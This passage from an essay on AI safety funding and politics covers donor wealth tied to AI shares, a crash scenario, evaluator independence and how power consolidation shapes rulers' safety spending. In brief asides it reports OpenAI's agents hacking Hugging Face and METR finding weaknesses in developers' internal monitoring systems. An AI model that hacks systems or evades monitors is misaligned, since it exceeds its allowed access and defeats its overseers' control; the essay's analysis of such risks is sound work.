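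Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, put the total for 2025 at more than $1bn, and Tuna told Stanford PACS that other donors provided over $200m of it. Forbes India's *Change agents* estimated that the couple had $11bn of personal wealth, plus about $10bn in their foundation, Good Ventures.

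They also invested in Anthropic in 2021 and moved the shares into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites an upper estimate of 0.8% for their stake in the company. A stake of that size would have been worth around $11bn when Anthropic went public, more than Good Ventures' total assets a year earlier.

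The OpenAI Foundation is larger still. It held about $167bn in OpenAI shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), but gave away only about $41m in 2025. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the foundation promised at least $1bn for 2026, with health as a major focus.

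The charitable pledges of Anthropic's founders have also grown in value from about $38bn in March 2026. When Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on 19 November, the pledges were worth $112bn at the offer price of $83, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The shares closed that day at $97.17, which would make the pledges worth about $131bn. Their value had more than tripled in eight months, although none of the founders had promised to give a larger share.

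Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of shares with its own. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Nobody knows how much of this money will reach safety work. The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press (via KSL) that few technology executives have "managed to empty the safe". Charities working on global health and animal welfare also hope for some of the money.

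Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the public listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could add about $40bn a year to American giving across all causes. The figure assumes donors spend 10% of their assets each year. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the value of the companies under scrutiny. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, received $36m from Coefficient in November 2025.

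### What a crash would do

A crash is easy to imagine. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s $2 trillion IPO warns of ‘self-preserving’ AI and data center backlash* reports that a Chinese technology index fell 40% in four months in 2026. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the American Nasdaq index had fallen more than 11% since early October.

Suppose AI shares lose 75% of their value, about as much as the Nasdaq lost between 2000 and 2002, and the donors' other assets lose 40%. The starting values below come from different dates, so the total is only a rough guide.

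| Source of money | Before the crash | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures | $10bn | $6bn |
| Moskovitz and Tuna's personal wealth | $11bn | $6.6bn |
| Their former Anthropic stake, at the upper estimate | $11bn | $2.8bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | $167bn | $42bn |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | $112bn | $28bn |
| Total | $311bn | $85bn |

After a crash of this size, the donors would still have about 46 times what Manifund expects the whole field to receive in 2026, so they could continue to pay for safety work. But they might pay for less of it, because many donors plan to give a set percentage of their assets each year and don't like selling shares at a low price.

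The damage would depend on how much the field relied on AI fortunes. Suppose the OpenAI Foundation's $0.25bn is the only AI money in the $1.85bn for 2026, and every donor cuts its giving in proportion to its losses. Funding falls by 45%, to about $1bn. Now suppose the field has grown to $5bn a year, with $4bn of it from AI fortunes. The same crash cuts funding by 68%, to $1.6bn. The field still has more money than in the first case, but it has to cancel over two-thirds of its work.

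The first case is a little too optimistic because some of today's other donors also own AI shares. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large funding round. Epoch AI invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor companies, so those reserves could shrink along with its donors' fortunes.

Epoch makes a good argument for holding such investments. If AI advances quickly, the shares rise and safety groups have more money when they most need it, while if AI disappoints, they have less money but also less to worry about. The argument works best when share prices follow AI's abilities. But high interest rates or too much debt could also cause a crash, and safety groups would then have less money even though a model that can break into computer networks could still do so.

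The crash would affect developers too. Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to spend about $895bn on computing, with about $70bn due within a year. The company raised about $105bn from the listing and a private share sale, more than enough to cover the first year's spending. Its reported loss of $104bn over nine months is less serious than it sounds, because about $94bn came from a change in the value of its financing agreements, mostly because the company had become more valuable.

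The salaries of safety researchers are tiny compared with those sums. A company short of cash would be more tempted to cut the computing power used for safety experiments, because it could rent those chips to paying customers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on the day of the listing that the company would not bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, but he has not yet faced a collapse in the share price.

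Normally, a researcher who loses a job at a company might find work at a nonprofit, or the other way round. Open Philanthropy was able to rescue some FTX grantees because it still had money. But if donors and developers both depend on the price of AI shares, they may have to cut back at the same time.

### Could a crash make AI safer?

Some safety campaigners would welcome a crash. AI companies would have less money for lobbying, and politicians would no longer fear that regulation might end a boom. Artists, environmentalists and workers who already want restrictions would face a weaker opponent. Developers would also buy fewer chips, which could slow the race to build more powerful systems.

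Financial crashes have led to major laws. The United States created its main securities regulator after the crash of 1929 and rewrote its banking rules after 2008. But those laws dealt with the practices that people blamed for each crash. An AI crash would more naturally lead to rules about debt and misleading investors than about extreme risks. It might even make extreme risks harder to regulate, because many people would conclude that very powerful AI had been hype.

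Governments may also rush to help the industry. The blogger thezvi recounts in *AI #196* that a market fall in November 2026 prompted President Trump to reinstate Jensen Huang as head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Campaigners could still win better laws after a crash, but they would need staff to draft the laws and explain them to politicians. Groups that had lost two-thirds of their funding might miss the opportunity.

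### Can AI money pay for independent scrutiny?

METR is a nonprofit that tests AI agents and reviews companies' claims about safety. In September 2026 the Substack writer Kevin Bass (2026) accused it of depending on Anthropic's success. He argued that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares enrich the foundations that fund METR and journalism about AI risk, so none of these groups can let the company fail. He said METR was on Anthropic's payroll. Protos reported the accusation without checking whether it was true.

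Moskovitz replied that he gets no personal benefit from the shares, and Berger replied that they did not go to Coefficient Giving. METR says on its website that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of leading developers. But developers give it free use of their models. METR lists Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Britain's AI Security Institute among its supporters, but not Good Ventures or Coefficient.

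The payroll claim therefore looks wrong, but the wider concern is reasonable. Suppose a foundation owns $11bn of Anthropic shares and also funds an evaluator. If a damaging report lowers the share price by 10%, the foundation loses $1.1bn, far more than the roughly $71m METR raised from all its donors in six months. The foundation's managers might worry about losing money they had planned to give away, even if they gain nothing personally. METR's supporters also include funds that pool money from many donors, so readers can't rule out every indirect link from its published list.

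METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has acknowledged that METR isn't immune to conflicting incentives. At the time, it was still open to donations from some employees of AI companies, but it has since banned such donations. METR's *Updates* (2026) announced that its researchers had found new weaknesses in the internal monitoring systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI. That shows METR will publish unwelcome findings, though outsiders can't know whether it would publish one that threatened a company's survival.

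Critics also disagree about the direction of the donors' influence. Bass thinks their money pays for exaggerated warnings. Transformer reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has publicly accused Coefficient of not funding her organisation because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Transformer disclosed that its own publisher gets most of its money from Coefficient. Moskovitz has said that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down", which an investor trying to raise Anthropic's share price would be unlikely to say.

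Evaluators that refused all AI money would have to find someone else to pay them, a problem the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian raises in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). If developers paid directly, an evaluator could lose its income by upsetting a customer. Government money would avoid that conflict, but it would make evaluators depend on politicians.

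## When safety becomes identified with one political side

An official may believe that a danger is real and still refuse to pay for work against it, because their supporters have come to see that work as belonging to the other party. Funding it could bring a challenger at the next primary, lose them donors or cost them a promotion. In the rule for the next dollar, P is the penalty that others impose for not paying. Here others impose a penalty for paying, so the official pays only while

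−δ′(x)·B + P − K ≥ λ

where K is the political price of the next unit of safety spending.

The political damage from funding safety work often depends little on the amount spent. A hostile broadcaster can attack a minister for funding the other side's pet agency whether it gets $10m or $100m. Fixed damage of this kind doesn't change how much an actor spends unless it exceeds the net gain from spending, in which case the actor spends nothing. On the curve used earlier, an actor with $200bn at stake spends $6.9bn to reduce its expected loss by $10bn, for a net gain of about $3.1bn. It would still spend the full $6.9bn if the political damage were equivalent to losing $2bn, but nothing if the damage were equivalent to losing $4bn.

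Supporters may also react to a word, person or movement they recognise rather than to the work itself. An official can therefore sometimes avoid a backlash by renaming the work.

### Politics, doubt or a shortage of money?

Officials rarely admit that they cut a programme to please their supporters. They may also sincerely doubt the danger, or need the money for something else. These explanations lead to different predictions:

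| What to look at | Ordinary budget cut | Honest doubt about the risk | Political price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar work without the label | Loses money too | Loses money if it addresses the same risk | Keeps its money |
| The same work under a new name | Still loses money | Still loses money | Survives |
| Experts with ties to the other side | Keep their jobs if the budget allows | Keep their jobs if their evidence is good | Lose their jobs |
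| New evidence of danger | Changes little | Changes officials' minds | Changes little until supporters or voters move |

People tend to adopt their party's beliefs, so an official who starts by avoiding a subject for political reasons may come to sincerely doubt that it matters.

### The American AI institute keeps its budget and loses its voice

The US government created its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, shortly after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, removing the basis for a reporting rule that the government later withdrew. He didn't issue a fuller order of his own until June 2026, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). New presidents often cancel their predecessors' orders, so the revocation alone is weak evidence that AI safety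 had become partisan. But Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal this one, partly because, they said, it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department, which runs the institute, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security. Yet he kept the institute's voluntary agreements with developers and told it to test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He also told it to resist burdensome foreign regulation. FedScoop judged that its main role was largely unchanged, whereas Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness.

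The budget supports FedScoop's reading. CAISI received $10m in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Congress set the first of those budgets while Biden was president. A government that thought the testing was worthless could easily have cut this funding, and one that needed money everywhere would probably have cut it too.

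The centre had much more trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and dropped him within days. A Commerce official told Mitchell (2026) only that the department had decided to move in a different direction (*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that he was the third testing chief the administration had lost in about a year.

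Burns's case looks partisan, but the administration may have been punishing a company rather than a party. Two months earlier, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. The effect on safety work is similar either way. Few people know how to test the most capable models, and many of them learned at a handful of developers, so a rule against hiring from one developer leaves even fewer candidates.

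In June 2026 the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models. Secrecy could be reasonable, because a detailed account of a model's hacking skills might help attackers, and the president's new order had asked other agencies to develop classified tests of those skills. But Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre keep working and, where possible, publish (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He hardly mentioned catastrophe. He praised the centre for exposing security flaws in Chinese models and helping American companies stay ahead, which are arguments a Republican can make with little political risk.

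By November the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but still no permanent director. Officials had asked it to report informally to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Critics feared that the White House would soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others hoped the move would bring it more influence and money. A White House official quoted in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

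Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concluded in July that the centre was not under threat but that the administration had sidelined it. The centre's tests of two Anthropic models seem to have had little influence on officials' decision to restrict them in June. An official who wants to avoid a fight in Congress can stop listening to an agency without touching its budget, so tracking only the $10m would not have revealed that the centre had been sidelined.

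### Effective altruism becomes a target

Supporters of a political side can more easily dislike a group of people than a testing method. In September 2026 several officials attacked effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money or time. Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, helped found the movement, and many of its members work on AI safety. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Defense Department, now called the Department of War, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that one of its under secretaries called the movement's ideology "dangerous".

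The movement is an easy target for Republicans. In a 2024 survey, 70% of its members placed themselves on the left. The movement also has longstanding ties to Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, has described warnings about AI as the product of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials.

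People's politics are poor evidence of whether their warnings are true, though it is fair to question how much influence a few donors have over AI safety. The warnings that September also came from well outside the movement. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both supported Dario Amodei's call to slow down, and Musk had spent more than $250m helping to elect Trump in 2024.

### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

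Trump's statements changed within a day. On Sunday 13 September he told reporters in Ireland that "we can put guardrails" on AI, though he blamed "negative forces" for the warnings, according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. The next day he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". Basu notes that he grouped it with climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic.

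Within three weeks Trump had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the companies in the accord agreed to work with independent auditors. In November he told CBS that he didn't mind guardrails and was open to working with Democrats on them. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* notes that he said this just after the Democrats won the midterm elections. According to Vesti.bg's *Тръмп е готов да работи с демократите по предпазни мерки*, the Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027.

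New evidence about AI can't explain a change between a Sunday and a Monday. The November remarks fit an electoral explanation better, since the president now needed Democratic votes to pass anything. However, he said throughout that the United States must not fall behind China, and someone could hold that view honestly whatever their supporters thought. If so, the obstacle is the consequences of losing a race rather than K. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* notes that it also remained unclear how much regulation he would accept.

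His administration's actions suggest that it took some AI risks seriously. In June the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its two most advanced models on national security grounds, and in his September posts Trump boasted of stopping the company from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. A person can fear AI hacking and dismiss the risk of an AI takeover without contradiction. But the same tests, safeguards and monitoring help with both, and officials found it easier to support them as security measures.

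The parties had not fully taken sides on AI safety. Hindustan Times' *The Silicon Valley Campaign to Win Trump Over on AI Regulation* describes how Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Senator Josh Hawley opposed federal efforts to block state AI laws. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said AI needed some guardrails. That same month Barack Obama urged Democrats to campaign on a plan for AI safety. Such a campaign might win Democrats votes, but it could also make AI safety harder for Republicans to support.

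### Britain changes one word

In February 2025, four months before the United States renamed its institute, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Three days earlier, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said he hadn't come to talk about AI safety.

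A Conservative government founded Britain's AI Safety Institute in 2023 and a Labour government kept it, so it was not identified with either major party and ministers had little to fear from their own voters. They had more reason to worry about Washington, where the word "safety" had become politically awkward.

Funding continued after the word "safety" was dropped. The Associated Press report carried by ABC News puts the annual budget of the American centre, CAISI, at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies a British budget of about $80m. Transformer's comparison implies a little under $90m, because it includes a loan that raised CAISI's funding to about $15m in 2026. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff. The £120m announced in October 2026 was in addition to the British institute's existing budget.

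Research on keeping AI under human control also continued, and the institute launched its Alignment Project after the name change. The clearest loss was work on bias, which Kyle had ruled out. Britain seems to have kept funding work on the most severe risks under a new label.

### Vaccines after Covid-19

Covid-19 vaccines show what can happen when ordinary voters take sides. In 2020 the first Trump administration spent billions of dollars developing them, but by the end of 2021 Republicans were much less likely than Democrats to be vaccinated. Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023) found that among registered voters in Florida and Ohio, excess deaths were 43% higher for Republicans than for Democrats after all adults could get the vaccines.

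In August 2025, Trump's health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500m at the federal office that prepares for pandemics and biological attacks. Developers can design an mRNA vaccine within days of learning a virus's genetic sequence, while growing flu vaccines in eggs, the traditional method, takes about six months, so the projects were a form of insurance against a fast-moving pandemic.

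Kennedy said the money would go to other kinds of vaccine, so this wasn't an ordinary budget cut. He claimed that mRNA vaccines didn't protect effectively against infections such as Covid-19 and flu. Most vaccine scientists rejected that reading of the evidence, which also shows strong protection against severe illness and death. But Kennedy had campaigned against vaccines for years and probably believed what he said.

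Kennedy's decision may therefore have been an honest mistake, but politics better explains why he was in a position to make it. By 2025 a Republican president could appoint a vaccine critic as health secretary and lose few supporters, while a Republican senator who voted against the nominee risked a primary challenge. Bill Cassidy, a Republican senator and doctor, voted to confirm Kennedy despite his doubts and later criticised the cancellations.

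Renaming mRNA vaccines would not have helped much, because millions of people had already decided whether they wanted one. "AI safety" can become "AI security" because few voters know what the institute's researchers do.

### What Congress quietly restored

American science funding as a whole fared better under a hostile president than the vaccine projects. Trump asked Congress to cut the fiscal 2026 budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for much basic research, by about 57%. Congress cut it by nearly 4%, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. The Senate Appropriations Committee also rejected a $150m cut to the research and standards work of CAISI's parent agency. The Senate passed the spending bill by 82 to 15 and the House by 397 to 28, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Passes FY 2026 Commerce, Justice & Science Appropriations Bill*.

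Sudip Parikh, who leads the American Association for the Advancement of Science, told Riddle in *President Trump aimed to cut science funding* that spending bills were among the last places where the parties still worked together. Few voters read these bills, so politicians can use them to support a programme with little political risk. CAISI has also benefited from the parties' willingness to cooperate. A House committee unanimously backed a bill to give it $20m a year and a permanent legal basis. The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will need closer to $100m, and even Trump's science adviser told Congress that it could use more money.

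Research money that Congress approves may not reach laboratories. In July 2026 members of Congress asked about nearly $1bn in held-up National Science Foundation grants, and *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) describes a proposal to let political appointees choose which research to fund. The president has also tried again to cut the foundation's budget, requesting a reduction from $8.8bn to $4.0bn for 2027, according to *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026). This time a House committee voted 32–28 for a 31% cut to science agencies, as Mondaq's *A Bipartisan Bright Spot* (2026) reports, while the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* keeps the foundation at $8.8bn.

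Voters were less divided over AI than their leaders were. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed down. The survey predates the attacks of September 2026, which don't seem to have calmed people. Forlini cites a later Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. But a Republican official has more to fear from a few angry donors and primary voters than from a large majority that mildly supports AI rules and votes on other issues.

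### How long does the damage last?

A hostile position can fade quickly if it belongs mainly to a leader. Trump's language softened within two months, and Congress restored most of the science money within a year of his asking to cut it. The position lasts longer once it becomes part of voters' identity. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, a Republican, campaigned for president on a promise to fight the greenhouse effect. Almost four decades later another Republican president called climate change a hoax. Coal and oil companies had a financial stake in that change, as AI companies and their investors do now.

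Legal limits and staff losses can also outlast the dispute that caused them. By September 2021, at least 26 American states had passed laws limiting the powers of public health officials, and these laws will still apply in the next pandemic unless they are repealed. Skilled teams are slow to rebuild. If an agency of 100 specialists lost half its staff whenever a hostile party took office, and could hire only ten people a year under a friendly one, it would never get back to 100. With the parties alternating every four years, its staff would eventually swing between 40 and 80.

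In December 2026 the politics of AI safety looked more like those of the science budget than those of vaccines. The hostility came mostly from officials around one president, and both parties in Congress were still willing to pay for testing. A new president could reverse much of it within months, although the experts who had left might not come back. That would become much harder if Republican and Democratic voters began to disagree sharply about whether AI needs safety rules.

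## How consolidated power changes what rulers pay for

A ruler who controls the courts, the army and the election count has much less to fear from cutting safety work than a politician who must eventually face voters. Power consolidation is a lasting shift of decisions to fewer people, who depend less on everyone else. It affects the rule for the next dollar in two opposite ways. It lowers P, because fewer people can punish the ruler for neglecting safety, but it can raise B, because someone who owns much of the economy has more to lose in a catastrophe.

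### Why a small group prefers private rewards

The argument that consolidation reduces safety spending has four steps:

1. Rulers spend money to keep the support they need to stay in power.
2. Consolidation shrinks the group whose support they need.
3. A small group is cheaper to satisfy with private rewards than with public goods.
4. Public safety is a public good, so it loses money.

*Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) uses the term "winning coalition" for the people whose support a ruler needs to stay in power. Every adult in Saddam Hussein's Iraq could vote, but Saddam needed only the Republican Guard and his own clan, whereas Bill Clinton needed tens of millions of voters.

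Suppose a ruler can either split 50 units of reward among a coalition of supporters or spend the same money on flood defences worth 1 unit to every resident. In a coalition of 10, each member would get 5 units and so would prefer the cash. In a coalition of 1,000, each would get only 0.05 units and would prefer the defences. In a country of a million people, the defences are worth a million units in total, but that gives the ruler with 10 supporters no political reason to build them.

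Real rulers offer a mixture. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, model a ruler who buys g units of public goods at a price of p each, and gives z units of private goods to each of W coalition members. The total cost is

p·g + W·z

so the size of the coalition acts as the price of private rewards. A supporter's satisfaction is √g + √z, which means that each extra unit of either kind is worth less than the one before. If revenue is fixed, the best package a rival could offer the coalition spends this share of the budget on public goods:

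W/(W + p)

When p is 100, the share is 9% for a coalition of 10, 50% for a coalition of 100 and 91% for a coalition of 1,000.

A ruler can retain supporters for less than a rival offers them, and keep the difference, because a rival who wins may later drop the supporters who defected. If the new ruler needs only 10 supporters and can choose them from 10,000 people, each defector has about a 1-in-1,000 chance of keeping a place.

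The third step is weakest when the danger is severe. If the 50 units would prevent a disaster that each supporter would pay 10 units to avoid, even the coalition of 10 prefers prevention to 5 units of cash each. Small coalitions are likely to neglect dangers they can tolerate or escape, but not necessarily those that would ruin them too.

### Rulers who don't need taxpayers

Rulers also need revenue, which gives them a reason to protect people outside the coalition. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, a government's revenue is

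R + N·r·φ(g)

N is the number of taxpayers, r is the tax rate, and φ(g) is how much each taxpayer produces, which rises with public goods. R is money that doesn't depend on citizens' work, such as oil income or foreign aid.

If a unit of flood defence costs 100 but raises tax revenue by 60 because fewer factories flood, its net cost is 40. A ruler who lives on oil money would not recover the 60. For a coalition of 10, the best package contains more than five times as much flood defence at a cost of 40 as it would at the full 100.

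Some public goods, such as free speech, make it easier for citizens to organise a revolt. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested the model and found that governments with plenty of unearned revenue responded to the threat of revolution by cutting public goods, and were more likely to become more authoritarian. Governments without such revenue provided more public goods and moved towards democracy.

These results belong to a long dispute about the "resource curse", the idea that oil and mineral wealth can leave a country worse governed. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 on a democracy scale from 0 to 10. He estimated that oil lowered the score of a country as dependent on it as Nigeria or Kuwait by about 1.5 points. He also estimated that new oil did more damage in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people, a discovery worth $10bn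 a year would lower the score by 0.93 points if income was $800 a person, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

Oil producers may differ from other countries in ways unrelated to oil. When Ross allowed for permanent differences between countries, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) argued that such differences had misled much of the earlier research, and found no resource curse in data going back to 1800.

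In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and found that oil's effect on democracy depended on the period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries, and oil had little effect on democracy. Then governments nationalised the industry or negotiated better terms. After 1980, countries without much oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and the effect remained after controlling for permanent differences between countries. The timing is good evidence for the revenue argument, because the change came when rulers began to receive the money.

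Researchers still disagree about whether oil income hinders democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* points to Latin America, where oil-rich countries have on average been more democratic than their neighbours.

A democracy score also doesn't measure how well a government protects people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income, a little over $8,000 a person, and each had a single autocrat for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog explain much of the difference by the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan took power during a rebellion, so he had good reason to win people over. A ruler with oil money can neglect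 the public, but may still spend the money on clinics if he fears a revolt.

### When AI does the work

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) extends the revenue argument to AI that can replace most human labour. Governments pay for schools, roads and courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax. If AI did the work more cheaply, most revenue would come from the companies that owned or used it, and spending on people would bring in little revenue. Drago and Laine suggest watching where tax comes from. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, whereas Saudi Arabia got about 75% of its revenue from oil.

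The resource curse would probably be worse with AI than with oil. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop other industries, while AI keeps improving. An oil state also needs people to run its ministries and guard its palaces, work that AI could do.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that even a totalitarian government depends on guards such as soldiers and police, who can refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt. Automated surveillance and weapons could remove that limit on its power. In the coalition model, AI would then raise R and shrink W at the same time, until the ruler needed only the few people who controlled the machines. This could happen without anyone planning it, for example if a government automated one department to save money and another to keep up with a foreign rival.

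The effect on safety spending could be large. Suppose a ruler values subjects only as taxpayers. A worker who would pay $10,000 a year for another 30 years is worth $300,000 to that ruler, compared with the $7m value used earlier for an American life. If AI takes over the job, the worker is worth nothing to the treasury, and a pensioner costs it money. The ruler would still have a financial reason to protect data centres and power stations, but not to monitor for a disease that kills only people.

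Existing democracies might avoid this. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 for every citizen. Retired people in many democracies pay little income tax, yet politicians work hard to please them because they vote. A government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes is therefore much less dangerous to them than one that no longer needs their votes. But Norway's government has always needed Norwegian workers and soldiers, so its success only partly shows what would happen in a country that needs neither.

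Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose taxing the use of AI models to replace lost taxes on labour, and want governments to act before they lose the incentive to help citizens. The tax would help fund a government but wouldn't by itself make it depend on its people again. *Position* also overstates the precedent by saying that most citizens of oil states such as Oman live in abject poverty, a claim that is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child deaths.

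### The stationary bandit

The economist Mancur Olson gave a reason why a secure ruler might treat his subjects better than an insecure one would. A roving bandit takes everything in a village and moves on, while a stationary bandit plans to rob the same village every year. The stationary bandit therefore benefits from leaving the farmers enough to plant next year's crop and protecting them from other bandits.

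Olson and Martin McGuire turned this into a formal model in 1996. A ruler who takes 40% of national income gets 40 cents of every extra dollar the country earns, so the ruler keeps paying for public goods as long as each dollar spent raises national income by at least $2.50. For a ruler who takes 80%, the threshold is $1.25.

Concentrated ownership can also solve the free-rider problem. A single owner of the ten companies in the first section would spend the full $16bn on prevention without persuading anybody. A ruler who owns much of a country is in a similar position.

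A sole ruler also has no rivals, so being careful no longer risks falling behind one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect the first country with sufficiently advanced AI to be able to stop every other AI programme. That country could then test its systems for as long as it liked.

That advantage comes only after someone has won, and the prospect of permanent dominance makes the race more dangerous. Amadori and colleagues add that the winning country might not stay stable. If generals and ministers fought over who controlled the AI, the race could start again inside the government.

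### Which dangers would a secure ruler pay to prevent?

Olson's argument works when the ruler shares the loss. That varies a great deal between dangers:

| Danger | What the ruler stands to lose | Likely effect of consolidation on safety spending |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Life, family and power | Could rise |
| Harm that falls only on subjects | Tax revenue, or nothing if AI does the work | Falls |
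| Harm from the ruler's own project | Little from the harm itself, but the project's benefits if it stops | Falls furthest |

If a ruler who controls a large economy would give up $10tn to avoid extinction, then on the curve from the first section they would spend about $46bn on prevention, which reduces the risk from 10% to 0.1%. That $46bn is roughly 25 times what the funders in Manifund's table expect to give to AI safety in 2026, but it is still too little for everyone else. If American lives are worth $7m each, the best level of spending for everyone else is about $100bn, which would leave a risk of around 1 in 230,000.

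The $46bn also depends on the ruler believing in the danger. Because of the winner's curse described earlier, someone who gained power by building a powerful AI system quickly was probably not among the most cautious competitors. In a country with many centres of power, others might act on warnings that one leader dismissed.

A ruler has much less incentive to prevent harm that falls only on subjects. An epidemic in a distant province might reduce tax revenue and perhaps cause unrest. Neither matters much if the ruler has private doctors and automated police, and the province's mines run without workers. Under Olson's argument, the ruler has a reason to protect the economy, but this is a reason to protect the people only while the economy depends on them.

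Rulers have the least reason to prevent harm from their own projects, because the safest course may be to abandon them. In 1958 Mao Zedong began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China and move its farmers into huge communes. Grain output fell by more than a quarter in two years. Local officials had reported imaginary record harvests, and the state took grain that villages needed to survive. China exported about 4 million tonnes of grain in 1959, and by many estimates around 30 million people died in the famine.

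Mao's government controlled nearly the whole economy, so it bore much of the loss in output from the Great Leap Forward. Olson's argument implies that it should have changed course quickly. But officials were afraid to report the truth, and admitting failure would have weakened Mao. When Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao dismissed him. A ruler with an enormous stake in a country can still lack the information to recognise a mistake or the willingness to admit it.

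### How long does the ruler expect to last?

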